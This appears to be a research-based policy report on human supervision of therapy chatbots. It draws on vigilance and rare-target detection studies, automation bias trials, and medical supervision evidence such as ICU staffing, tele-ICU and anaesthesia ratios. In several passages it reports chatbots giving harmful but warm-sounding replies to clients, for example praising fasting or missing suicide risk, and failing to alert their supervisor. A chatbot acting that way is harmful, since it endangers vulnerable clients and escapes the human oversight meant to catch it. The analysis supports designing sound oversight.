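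One explanation for the stricter criterion is probability matching. People start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. For the same reason, a therapist who begins a new job on high alert would start to let doubtful replies go after reading several hundred harmless ones.

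The decline should be smaller in a chat, because the chatbot's replies stay on the screen. Klein and Feltmate report the psychologist Donald Broadbent's conclusion that detection doesn't fall when signals stay in view. A therapist whose mind drifts for ten seconds can catch up, as a radar operator often could not, but the client will have read the reply by then. Most of the laboratory signals were flashes, tones or small movements, so these experiments are better evidence about staying alert than about judging a sentence.

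### Why people miss rare events

People miss rare things more often, even when they can take as long as they like over each item. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

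People can miss far more when each kind of target is very rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a phone game called Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Those frequencies are for each kind of item, and players were looking for 78 kinds at once. Harmful replies also come in many forms. If one reply in a thousand is harmful, one type, such as praise for a client's fasting, may appear only once in tens of thousands of replies.

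*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed far more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, so the true shift is probably smaller than the pooled figure.

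People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, and inattention may explain much of this effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Rare harms can therefore lower a supervisor's catch rate by making the supervisor less likely to pay attention, as well as less likely to notice a harm while paying attention.

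Fleck and Mitroff found that when people miss a rare object in a search, they have often seen it but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. When tools appeared in 2% of the images, people who couldn't correct their answers missed 31% of the tools, and people who could missed 10%. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, much faster than a therapist reads a conversation. Even so, the result is a reason to keep earlier replies in view and make it easy for the therapist to return to one.

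### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and a supervisor flags 80% of the harmful replies and 2% of the harmless ones. She catches 80 harmful replies and misses 20. She also flags 1,998 harmless replies, so only 80 of her 2,078 flags are correct, or about 4%.

If the supervisor interrupts the conversation every time she flags a reply, she disrupts about 25 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. Clients lose their train of thought, and some complain. Nobody complains about the 20 harmful replies she missed, because usually nobody knows about them. Nearly all the feedback she gets therefore encourages her to flag less.

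She can do that by waiting for stronger evidence, without becoming any worse at judging replies. The table shows the result if her sensitivity stays the same. It uses the standard model, in which harmful and harmless replies form two bell curves of equal width.

| How readily she flags | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of harmless replies | 80 of 100 | 1,998 | 4% |
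| 0.2% of harmless replies | 51 of 100 | 200 | 20% |
| Only as many flags as there are harmful replies | 37 of 100 | 63 | 37% |

If the supervisor used probability matching, her results would be those in the bottom row. More than a third of her flags would be correct, so she would look more competent, but she would miss 63 harmful replies instead of 20. An employer who judged supervisors by the share of their flags that were correct would reward her for this.

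Making false alarms less disruptive should help. If a flag only opens a second window where the supervisor can reread the exchange, she can handle many more flags than if each one stops the client's session. But she may still miss rare problems when she rereads. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people first picked the most suspicious item in each image and then decided whether it was a real target. The tendency to miss rare targets returned at that second decision.

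A supervisor's flags are right much more often where harm is common. If 10,000 of the 100,000 replies were harmful, the same supervisor would catch 8,000 of them and raise 1,800 false alarms, so 82% of her flags would be right. In Liao and colleagues' study, conversations with simulated users in suicidal crisis received several harmful marks each, so supervising only conversations with people in crisis may be closer to this case. A rule that concentrates supervision on dangerous moments gives the human an easier detection task than one that covers every session, if something can reliably identify those moments.

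### Accepting a fluent wrong answer

Automation bias can lead even a fully alert supervisor to let a bad reply through because the system is usually right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this bias into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. In the invented session, a therapist would make the first error by accepting the chatbot's warm reassurance, and the second by skipping the question about suicide because the chatbot had already moved on to the next step of the exercise.

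*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest drops in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong.

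*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from being misled by its errors. One group of physicians in Pakistan was given error-free advice from a language model, and the other group's advice included errors. The physicians could choose whether to use it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those with error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower and were 18.3 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first. The newsletter treats this as the harm done by using AI at all, but both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap may be help that the second group didn't get, rather than correct judgements that the errors overturned.

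*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to the AI more when an answer is hard to check. Explanations do not reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

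A therapist can seldom check on the spot whether a reassuring reply will do harm. California's vetoed SB 903 would have let trainees, who are more easily misled, supervise chatbots.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations, where some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient beforehand. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors without a report. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong report.

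The size of the bias evidently depends on the task and on how well the clinician knows the subject. In all these trials, professionals could ignore the advice in private. A therapist who rejects a chatbot's reply has to contradict it in front of the client, which is probably harder.

### What helps people keep noticing

Strong evidence supports taking breaks. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance. Klein and Feltmate describe a study in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance. A clinic could rotate supervisors or build short pauses into their work.

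Telling people to concentrate seems to do much less. Klein and Feltmate report that urging Mackworth's participants to pay special attention had no effect. Shalev describes a sharp improvement when a telephone message encouraged them to try harder, but the call may have worked because it interrupted them. Waiting for the call had made their performance worse overall, which is a bad sign for a therapist expecting another client to ring.

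Telling people how they are doing can reduce or remove the decline over time, according to Klein and Feltmate, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the rarity effect larger. This is probably because, when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The effect of feedback therefore depends on what people learn from it. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people report more cancers. A supervisor who regularly sees examples of harmful replies that others missed should become readier to speak up, but also more likely to raise false alarms.

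Making targets more frequent also works, within limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. When Becker and colleagues scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary trials, people found more of the real targets, but the benefit was mostly limited to targets that looked like the inserted ones. A clinic that used seeded tests this way would need to vary them, because practice on replies that encourage self-harm may not help a supervisor notice one that feeds a delusion.

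Recording supervisors is a weaker remedy for the rarity effect. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video-recording people as they searched improved their overall detection but did not reduce the rarity effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* did find a benefit from people's own interest in the task. A supervisor who cares about the client may therefore do better than one who only knows they are being recorded.

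### Taking part instead of watching

Live participation should avoid much of the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes vigilance, or monitoring for rare events, from sustained attention, which is active and continuous processing. It compares vigilance to driving down a long, empty highway and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. A therapist who has to answer the client is closer to the city driver. If Dewis and colleagues are right that mind wandering causes most of the rarity effect, taking part should reduce that effect too.

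A therapist who takes part in the conversation also learns things that someone who only watches would miss. If the therapist asks the client how she understood the chatbot's reply, it may turn out that she took it as agreement, even if the words looked harmless. A therapist who talks with the same client every week can also more easily notice dependence or a growing delusion.

It is less clear that participation protects against automation bias, which doesn't depend on boredom. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians received AI suggestions while they were still gathering information from a simulated patient, and the results showed a sign that they relied on the AI too much. A therapist in a three-way conversation has even more to do. They must listen, think of a reply and read the chatbot's messages at the same time, so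 they may follow the client closely and only skim the chatbot's messages.

None of these experiments compares a therapist who takes part with one who only watches, so the advantage of taking part is inferred from simpler tasks. That advantage also shrinks if the therapist does little more than post an occasional remark.

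## In the room, on video or on call: evidence from medicine

A therapist who joins a session by video may be fifty miles from the client, and a moderator for a companion chatbot may be in another country. People who write presence rules have to decide whether that is close enough to count as present. Hospitals have faced this question for decades, and researchers have tested some of their solutions in randomised trials.

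### Medicare's three levels

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for many services only if a doctor supervises them closely enough. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, sets the level for each service. For hospital outpatient tests, the definitions are in eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients*, part of the online text of the federal regulations. (A CAH, or critical access hospital, is a small rural hospital.)

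| Level | Where the doctor has to be | Nearest form of chatbot supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Anywhere; the doctor keeps overall direction and control | After-the-fact review |
| Direct | Immediately available to help throughout; in the office suite if the test takes place outside a hospital, but not necessarily in the room | On-call supervision |
| Personal | In the room during the procedure | Live watching, or live participation if the doctor helps |

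Medicare's supervision levels depend on how far away the supervisor is, while the rule in Colorado's act depends on how involved the supervisor is. A doctor who stands silently in the room provides personal supervision, Medicare's strictest level, but a therapist who did the same would probably break Colorado's rule. A therapist who talks with the client by video can satisfy it from another location.

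Distance matters less with a chatbot than with a scanner. A therapist at home can read the chatbot's replies and respond as easily and quickly as one in the next room. Being nearby helps only if somebody has to reach the client in person.

### What supervision by video allows

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, direct supervision generally meant that the doctor was on the premises. CMS relaxed this as an emergency measure, extended the change several times, and made it permanent from 1 January 2026. A doctor can now be "immediately available" through a live audio and video link. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary CY 2026* confirms that an audio-only link does not count.

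CMS made the change mostly for reasons of access and staffing. Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for Incident to Medicare Billing* (2026) says CMS had kept extending the measure after positive feedback on both. Venable's *Permanent Changes to the CMS Definition of Physician Direct Supervision* (2026) adds that the agency wanted to modernise its requirements while maintaining patient safety. Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS Finalizes Virtual Direct Supervision Extension and Rule Changes* reports that when CMS extended the measure through 2025, it said it was balancing safety, quality and programme integrity against access and the workforce. None of these accounts mentions a trial showing that a doctor on video prevents as much harm as one down the corridor.

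CMS did not extend the change to procedures, mostly operations, for which Medicare's payment includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. The National Law Review reports that the agency cited their clinical complexity and the importance of having a doctor there in person around the time of surgery. Another exception is that a teaching physician cannot be present by video when a trainee doctor and a patient are together in person, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026*. Even where video is allowed, AAPC, an organisation for medical coders, notes that CMS expects practitioners to judge what supervision each case needs.

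Under Medicare, "virtual presence" can mean on-call supervision, though the term suggests live watching. A rule that borrows Medicare's wording could therefore require little of the person on video. The doctor has to be available to join, but CMS explained in an earlier rule that the doctor does not have to observe the whole procedure. In the invented session, the therapist could meet that standard while writing up another client's notes with the video link ready.

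### A specialist in the building at night

If closer presence makes patients safer, the effect should show in intensive care, where patients can deteriorate within minutes. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested this at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Three residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) staffed the 24-bed unit every night. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a senior doctor who specialises in intensive care) also stayed on the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the residents and nurses could phone the daytime intensivists at home.

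The trial included 1,598 patients over a year. Patients did not leave intensive care any sooner when the intensivist was there. Of the patients admitted on intensivist nights, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the result was compatible with anything from 10% fewer deaths to 28% more. Kerlin and colleagues also found no benefit where they most expected one: among patients admitted at night, among the sickest, and during the months when the residents were newest.

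On a typical night, the intensivists on the unit examined four new patients and two existing ones, while the intensivists at home took two calls. The extra attention from having an intensivist on the unit didn't measurably change what happened to the patients.

Kerlin and colleagues offer several explanations. The unit already had intensivists by day, so there may have been little left to improve. Handing patients to a different doctor at night may have harmed some and helped others. Residents who could telephone a specialist may have provided equally good care. The night intensivist may also have saved some patients, but too few for a trial of this size to detect. Similarly, a chatbot rule meant to prevent rare suicides could save lives without any trial of ordinary size showing it.

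The result comes from one well-staffed teaching hospital, and presence may help more elsewhere. Kerlin and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of 49 US units, in which having an intensivist at night was linked to lower mortality, but only where patients did not routinely see one by day. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a neonatal unit where fewer premature babies died after a specialist or a senior trainee began staying in the building. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no link between a unit's night cover and its death rate. These were observational studies, so the units may have differed in other ways. Together with the trial, though, they suggest that an on-site supervisor helps most where the existing staff are least able to cope.

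### Senior doctors on the ward round

Finn and colleagues (2018) tested closer supervision on an ordinary hospital ward, where residents visited their patients each morning to review progress and plan treatment. For part of the trial, the senior doctor (the attending physician) joined these rounds for patients already on the ward. For the rest, the attending did not join but was available. Twenty-two attendings worked under both arrangements in random order, which removes much of the effect of differences between doctors.

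Over nine months, with 1,259 patients, the teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending joined the round and 107.6 when they did not. The rate was 15% lower with the attending there, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.21), so the trial did not show that joining the round prevents errors, nor did it rule out a useful benefit. Older studies, many of them small and not randomised, had generally favoured closer supervision.

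Interns, the most junior doctors, spoke less when the attending was present, for 55 minutes rather than 64. In surveys, 72% of interns said they felt autonomous with the attending present, compared with 91% without. The hospitalist Ciarkowski points out that this was a single hospital whose training programme emphasises autonomy, so interns there may have minded supervision more than others would. A client talking to a chatbot could also hold back in front of a therapist, which would be a loss if part of the chatbot's appeal is that people tell it things they would not tell a person.

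Doctors in both trials thought closer supervision improved care more than the measured outcomes showed. In the ward trial, all the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined the round, and 80% did when they stayed away. In Kerlin and colleagues' trial, most of the residents who answered a survey thought the night intensivist improved care, although fewer than half answered and the questions were worded positively. If a clinic asks its therapists whether their presence helps, they will probably say yes, and the clinic should not treat that answer as a measure of safety.

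### Remote intensive care

Hospitals without enough intensive care specialists can bring one in by video. Early studies of remote intensive care were encouraging. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* describes a comparison of 118,990 patients in 56 intensive care units before and after remote care began, in which deaths in the units fell by about 20%. *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU* followed 26,684 patients in three units and also found lower mortality after the service started, as well as fewer complications and lower costs.

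Before-and-after studies like these can easily give misleading results. A hospital that buys a remote service may hire nurses or adopt new treatment protocols in the same year, and survival may have been improving anyway. The study of three units used a method that allows for existing trends, but other changes made at the same time could still affect the result. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* also describes a study of more than 500 US hospitals, in which the fall in mortality was statistically significant at only a minority of the hospitals that adopted remote care.

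*Telemedicine in adult intensive care* (Pscheidl, Benstoem and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies. Only three were randomised, and none of them found that remote care reduced deaths. In one German trial, patients who received remote care were more than twice as likely to die in the unit. But staff had used the service more often for sicker patients, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for age, hospital and severity of illness. Evaluations of an on-call rule for chatbots will face the same bias, because supervisors will join the most dangerous conversations. Clients in those conversations may fare worse than others even if every intervention helps.

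TELESCOPE, the largest of the randomised trials, covered 30 intensive care units in Brazilian public hospitals. According to Critical Care Reviews, a remote intensivist led a daily video round from Monday to Friday in half of the units. The intensivist and the local bedside team went through a structured plan for each patient. The remote team also supplied treatment protocols and held monthly meetings about the unit's performance. The other units carried on as usual, and Empendium's *Randomized trial of tele–critical care* (2024) notes that they had no routine daily rounds led by an intensivist.

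Among 15,230 patients, the average stay was 8.1 days with remote rounds and 7.1 days without, a difference that could be due to chance. Hospital death rates were also similar, at 41.6% and 40.2%. The night-time trial had suggested that a specialist might add little to a unit that already had many good doctors. TELESCOPE tested remote specialists in units that lacked them and still found no benefit.

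The local teams accepted 74% of the remote doctors' 151,723 recommendations. But the rounds reached patients on only 68% of the eligible days, and nearly three-quarters of the patients arrived after the pandemic had begun. Length of stay also depends on whether another ward has a free bed, which a remote doctor can't arrange. Adriano Pereira, who co-led the trial, suggests in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024) that some units lacked the staff or equipment to benefit, and that a remote doctor may not be enough without nurses, therapists and pharmacists.

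TELESCOPE does not show whether continuous watching works, because the remote doctors only reviewed each patient at a set time each weekday and gave advice. If a patient deteriorated overnight, the remote intensivist would normally learn of it at the next round, which could be Monday if the last one was on Friday. Other remote services follow patients' vital signs day and night, and some let the remote doctor order treatment. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2021 meta-analysis that linked this authority to lower mortality. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of TELESCOPE would be a therapist who discusses each client's transcripts with the clinic every weekday. That might improve care in general, but it could not stop a harmful reply from reaching the client.

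A second trial, TELESCOPE 2, tests a fuller version of the service that adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, daily meetings about the patients at highest risk, and a channel for urgent calls. Its protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026), describes a plan to introduce this version in 25 Brazilian units at different times. The rounds are still on weekdays only, so this trial will not test continuous watching either. The protocol appeared in June 2026, before any results.

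### When states stopped requiring a supervisor

The dispute over nurse anaesthetists is more relevant to legal presence rules, because the law changed. US hospitals that take part in Medicare must normally have a doctor supervise nurse anaesthetists. The doctor can be an anaesthesiologist, who may be covering several operations, or the surgeon, who is busy operating. Since 2001, state governors have been able to opt their states out of the requirement.

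By 2005, 14 states had opted out of the requirement that physicians supervise nurse anaesthetists. *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians* (Dulisse and Cromwell, 2010) used Medicare records from 1999 to 2005 and found no evidence that deaths or complications increased as a result. The nurse anaesthetists' professional association paid for the study, which does not make the result wrong but is a reason to look closely at what the study compared.

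Opting out removed the legal requirement for supervision, but a hospital could still keep its own supervision policy, and a surgeon was in the operating room either way. If opting out changed the work little, deaths would change little too, however valuable good supervision might be. Billing records are also a poor guide to who was in the room, and they don't show what a supervisor did there.

Silber and colleagues (2000) reached a different conclusion in *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes*, which covered about 217,000 Medicare patients who had surgery in Pennsylvania. After adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals, they estimated 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anaesthesiologist directed the anaesthetic. But the study counted every death within 30 days, and some of those deaths may have had nothing to do with the anaesthetic. Hospitals without an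 anaesthesiologist may also have weaker care after surgery, which billing records show only in part.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Silber and colleagues compared patients who had a specialist with patients who did not, while Dulisse and Cromwell compared states that required supervision with states that did not. Having a specialist could help patients even if a rule requiring supervision by any doctor, who might be the surgeon, did not. Lewis and colleagues (2014) reviewed this literature for Cochrane in *Physician Anaesthetists versus Non-Physician Providers of Anaesthesia for Surgical Patients*. They found no randomised trials and could not determine which arrangement was safer.

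Evidence about trainees raises another problem of comparison. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found medication errors in about 0.1% of surgical cases at one hospital. The risk was markedly higher when a supervised resident or intern gave the anaesthetic than when an attending gave it personally. This suggests that supervision did not bring beginners up to an expert's standard. The study had no group of unsupervised beginners, so it doesn't show how many more errors they would have made alone. Anyone evaluating Colorado's rule also has to choose a comparison, because a chatbot with a therapist could be safer than a chatbot alone and still be less safe than the therapist alone.

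### Contrast injections

Radiology departments inject contrast media to make organs and blood vessels easier to see on a scan. A very small number of patients have a severe allergic reaction and need adrenaline within minutes. Medicare generally requires direct supervision for these injections, and AHRA's *Supervision Requirements in 2026* confirms that a doctor can now provide direct supervision of imaging by video. Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Permanent Virtual Direct Supervision for Diagnostic Tests* reports that CMS adopted the change as proposed.

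A radiologist on video can see that a patient is flushed and struggling to breathe, tell a reaction from a panic attack, and order the right drug, but someone beside the scanner has to inject it. Staff on site therefore do part of the supervisor's job, even though the definition of direct supervision covers only the doctor. A department could comply and still be unsafe if the technologist had never been taught to treat a reaction, or if the adrenaline was locked in another room.

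Severe reactions are so rare that it would be hard to compare outcomes between on-site and remote supervision. In a Japanese study of more than 300,000 injections, Katayama and colleagues (1990) found severe reactions in 0.04% of those that used the newer, non-ionic media. A department that gives 10,000 such injections a year would see about four. If 5% of severe reactions ended badly with a doctor on site and 10% did with a doctor on video, a trial would need more than 400 severe reactions in each group to detect the difference reliably, and so more than a million injections in each. Years of remote supervision without a bad outcome in one department would therefore be very weak evidence that it was as safe.

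The same division of work applies when a client is in danger. A remote therapist can correct a harmful reply, ask about suicidal intent and keep talking with the client. But if the client has already taken an overdose, the therapist needs someone who can get to her, and can't send an ambulance without knowing where she is. A rule that permits remote supervision should therefore require the clinic to confirm the client's location and an emergency contact at the start of each session. China's rules already require the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis, but a relative who lives three hours away can't reach the client quickly either.

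### Watching continuously

Psychiatric wards, unlike any of the trials so far, use supervisors who do nothing but watch. When a patient seems likely to attempt suicide, a staff member may keep the patient in sight constantly, sometimes within arm's reach. With intermittent observation, which is less intensive, staff might check on the patient every fifteen minutes.

Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide by Mental Health In-Patients under Observation*, examined 113 suicides in the UK between 2006 and 2012. Most of the patients were under intermittent observation, and five were under constant observation. The difference is not surprising, because a patient can die in the minutes between two checks. Deaths were linked to staff who were inexperienced, did not know the patient or did not follow procedure. In some hospitals, staff have broken procedure by recording checks that nobody made.

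Five patients died under constant observation in seven years, even though someone was assigned to each of them full time. The share of attempts that observers stopped is unknown, because nobody counted the stopped attempts. The smaller number of deaths also doesn't prove that constant observation is safer, since far fewer patients may have been under it at any one time.

Bowers and colleagues (2008) compared self-harm on 136 acute psychiatric wards over six months, in *Relationship between Service Ecology, Special Observation and Self-Harm during Acute In-Patient Care*. Self-harm was lower on wards that used more intermittent observation, had more qualified nurses or ran fuller programmes of activities, but not on wards that used more constant observation. The result doesn't support the idea that more observation always means less self-harm, though wards probably use constant observation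 most when they have the patients at greatest risk, which could hide a real benefit.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinical observers to engage positively with the patient, which favours live participation over watching alone. It also says that one person should not observe for more than two hours without a break. That is much longer than the half hour or so in which most of the vigilance decrement (the decline in attention during monitoring) occurs, although a nurse who is talking with the patient should stay attentive longer than someone watching a radar screen.

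Hospitals also watch patients who might fall. Traditionally, a sitter stays in the room. With video monitoring, a technician elsewhere watches several patients live on screens. If one starts to climb out of bed, the technician can immediately speak to them through a loudspeaker, and calls a nurse if they do not stop.

*Sitters as a Patient Safety Strategy to Reduce Hospital Falls* (Greeley and colleagues, 2020) found little good evidence that adding sitters reduces falls. Somewhat better evidence suggested that video monitoring lets hospitals use fewer sitters without more patients falling. Most of these studies compared the same hospital before and after a change, a weakness they share with the early work on remote intensive care. If sitters prevent few falls, a technician watching by video can match them while also preventing few.

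Falls are also much easier to recognise than harmful replies. A patient who swings both legs over the side of the bed looks much the same each time, and the technician needs only a second to understand it. In the catch-rate chain, video monitoring makes noticing easy, and the loudspeaker gives the technician a quick first response. A therapist can respond just as quickly by typing a sentence into the chat, but first has to work out what is wrong with a warm but harmful answer.

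### What a chatbot cannot do for its supervisor

The doctors in these trials supervised trained people who could ask for help. In Kerlin and colleagues' trial, residents had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a senior doctor within an hour, whether that doctor was on the unit or at home. Nurses could also telephone, and intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or breathing changes. Supervision by telephone worked well partly because monitors could alert staff to problems and several people could call the doctor.

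On-site staff who can handle most problems may only occasionally need to call for remote help. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* describes a unit that replaced its night intensivist with telemedicine and added two nurse practitioners. Staff used the mobile video unit about ten times a month. With experienced nurses at the bedside, so few calls may mean that little went wrong. If a chatbot called its supervising therapist that rarely, the clinic could not tell whether the conversations were safe or the chatbot had failed to detect dangerous ones.

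A chatbot that misreads a client may give a harmful reply and, for the same reason, fail to call for help. In the invented session, it takes the client's remark about her family as a sign of love, so it has no reason to alert anyone. A resident who feels uneasy about a patient can telephone for advice without knowing what is wrong. A chatbot that has misread a client is likely to continue confidently unless separate software checks the conversation, and such checks can be too lenient, as the early automated judge in VERA-MH was.

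With on-call supervision, the first detection of danger depends on an alarm instead of the therapist's own attention and judgement. In the earlier example, the therapist spotted 42% of the harmful replies (0.7 × 0.6). An alarm would have to flag more than that to do better, even if the therapist believed every correct alert and responded as quickly as someone who was already reading. Good software might manage this for open statements of suicidal intent, but it would have more trouble with a harmful reply that sounds kind.

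The null results from intensive care are therefore weak evidence that a therapist on call is as good as one in the conversation, because they come from places where someone competent was already with the patient. A client alone with a chatbot has nobody comparable, so their situation is more like that of the poorly staffed units where a specialist at night seemed to help. TELESCOPE is a reason not to rely too heavily on that comparison, since weak units did not benefit from a specialist who visited on a schedule.

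Medicare's phrase "immediately available" works because a nurse or technologist can decide when to get the doctor. A drafter who uses the phrase for a chatbot has to replace that person's judgment. The statute or its regulations should list the events that must bring the therapist in, such as any mention of suicide, and require the clinic to test whether its software recognises those events when the client only hints at them.

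## How many interactions one person can supervise

Even if a clinic lists every event that requires the therapist to step in, the therapist may be busy with another client when one occurs. Colorado's act sets no supervision ratio, so a clinic could try to have one therapist supervise ten sessions at once. The best evidence on dividing a supervisor's attention this way comes from surgery. In many US hospitals, one anaesthesiologist supervises several operations at the same time, while a nurse anaesthetist or a resident stays with each patient.

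### One anaesthesiologist, several operations

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) analysed 578,815 adults who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, in 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering at once. An anaesthesiologist who covered two operations for the first half of a procedure and four for the second half would count as covering three. The researchers sorted patients into four groups by this average and matched them on patient, operation and hospital characteristics.

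The researchers counted patients who died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication. The adjusted rate was 5.06% when the anaesthesiologist covered one to two operations at a time, 5.25% with two to three, and 5.75% with three to four. The odds were 15% higher in the busiest group than in the one-to-two group (95% confidence interval 9% to 21%), which is about seven more patients per 1,000. If the heavier workload caused the whole difference, it harmed roughly 460 of the 67,010 patients in the busiest group. Because the comparison group included anaesthesiologists covering up to two operations, the results don't show whether undivided attention would be safer still.

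The study was observational, and matching can only balance factors that are in the records. A hospital that is short of anaesthesiologists on a given day may also be short of nurses, which would produce the same pattern. The complications included infections and bleeding, some of which had little to do with the anaesthetic. With half a million patients, even a small bias can look like a firm result. Kheterpal, a co-author, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that other researchers need to replicate the finding.

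A smaller study, *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time*, covered 15,084 operations and found no significant difference in complications or deaths between anaesthesiologists who worked alone and those who supervised others. It compared types of team, not the number of operations each supervisor covered, and it was too small to rule out an effect like the one Burns and colleagues found. With three equal groups and similar complication rates, a study of that size would miss a true difference of seven per 1,000 about two times in three.

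Each of these patients, unlike a client with a chatbot, had a trained person beside them throughout, so having one therapist supervise four sessions at once could do more harm than the surgical figures suggest. Limits in anaesthesia already depend on who is being supervised. In 2012, accreditation rules let an anaesthesiologist supervise no more than two residents at once. For nurse anaesthetists, who are fully trained, Medicare pays an anaesthesiologist to direct up to four cases at once, according to a letter from the nurse anaesthetists' professional association, AANA, to the US health department. By the same logic, someone drafting a rule for chatbots would set a low limit for an untested one and raise it only on evidence.

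### When two clients need help at once

Suppose each session needs the supervisor 2% of the time, and trouble in one session has no bearing on trouble in another. With n sessions, the chance that two or more need her at the same moment is

1 − 0.98ⁿ − n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

Here 0.98ⁿ is the chance that no session needs her, and the last term is the chance that exactly one does.

| Sessions | Chance that two or more need her at a given moment | Chance that a client who needs her is competing with another |
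| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 20 | 6% | 32% |
| 50 | 26% | 63% |

With twenty sessions, the supervisor faces competing demands 6% of the time, or about half an hour in an eight-hour shift. But when a client needs her, someone else needs her too nearly a third of the time, so the right-hand column is the better measure of how safe a clinic's ratio is.

How long people wait depends on how the 2% is made up. It could be one minute in every fifty-minute session, or ten minutes in one session out of ten. The table is the same in both cases, but waiting for a one-minute correction costs a client very little, while someone who needs a ten-minute conversation about suicide may leave before the supervisor is free.

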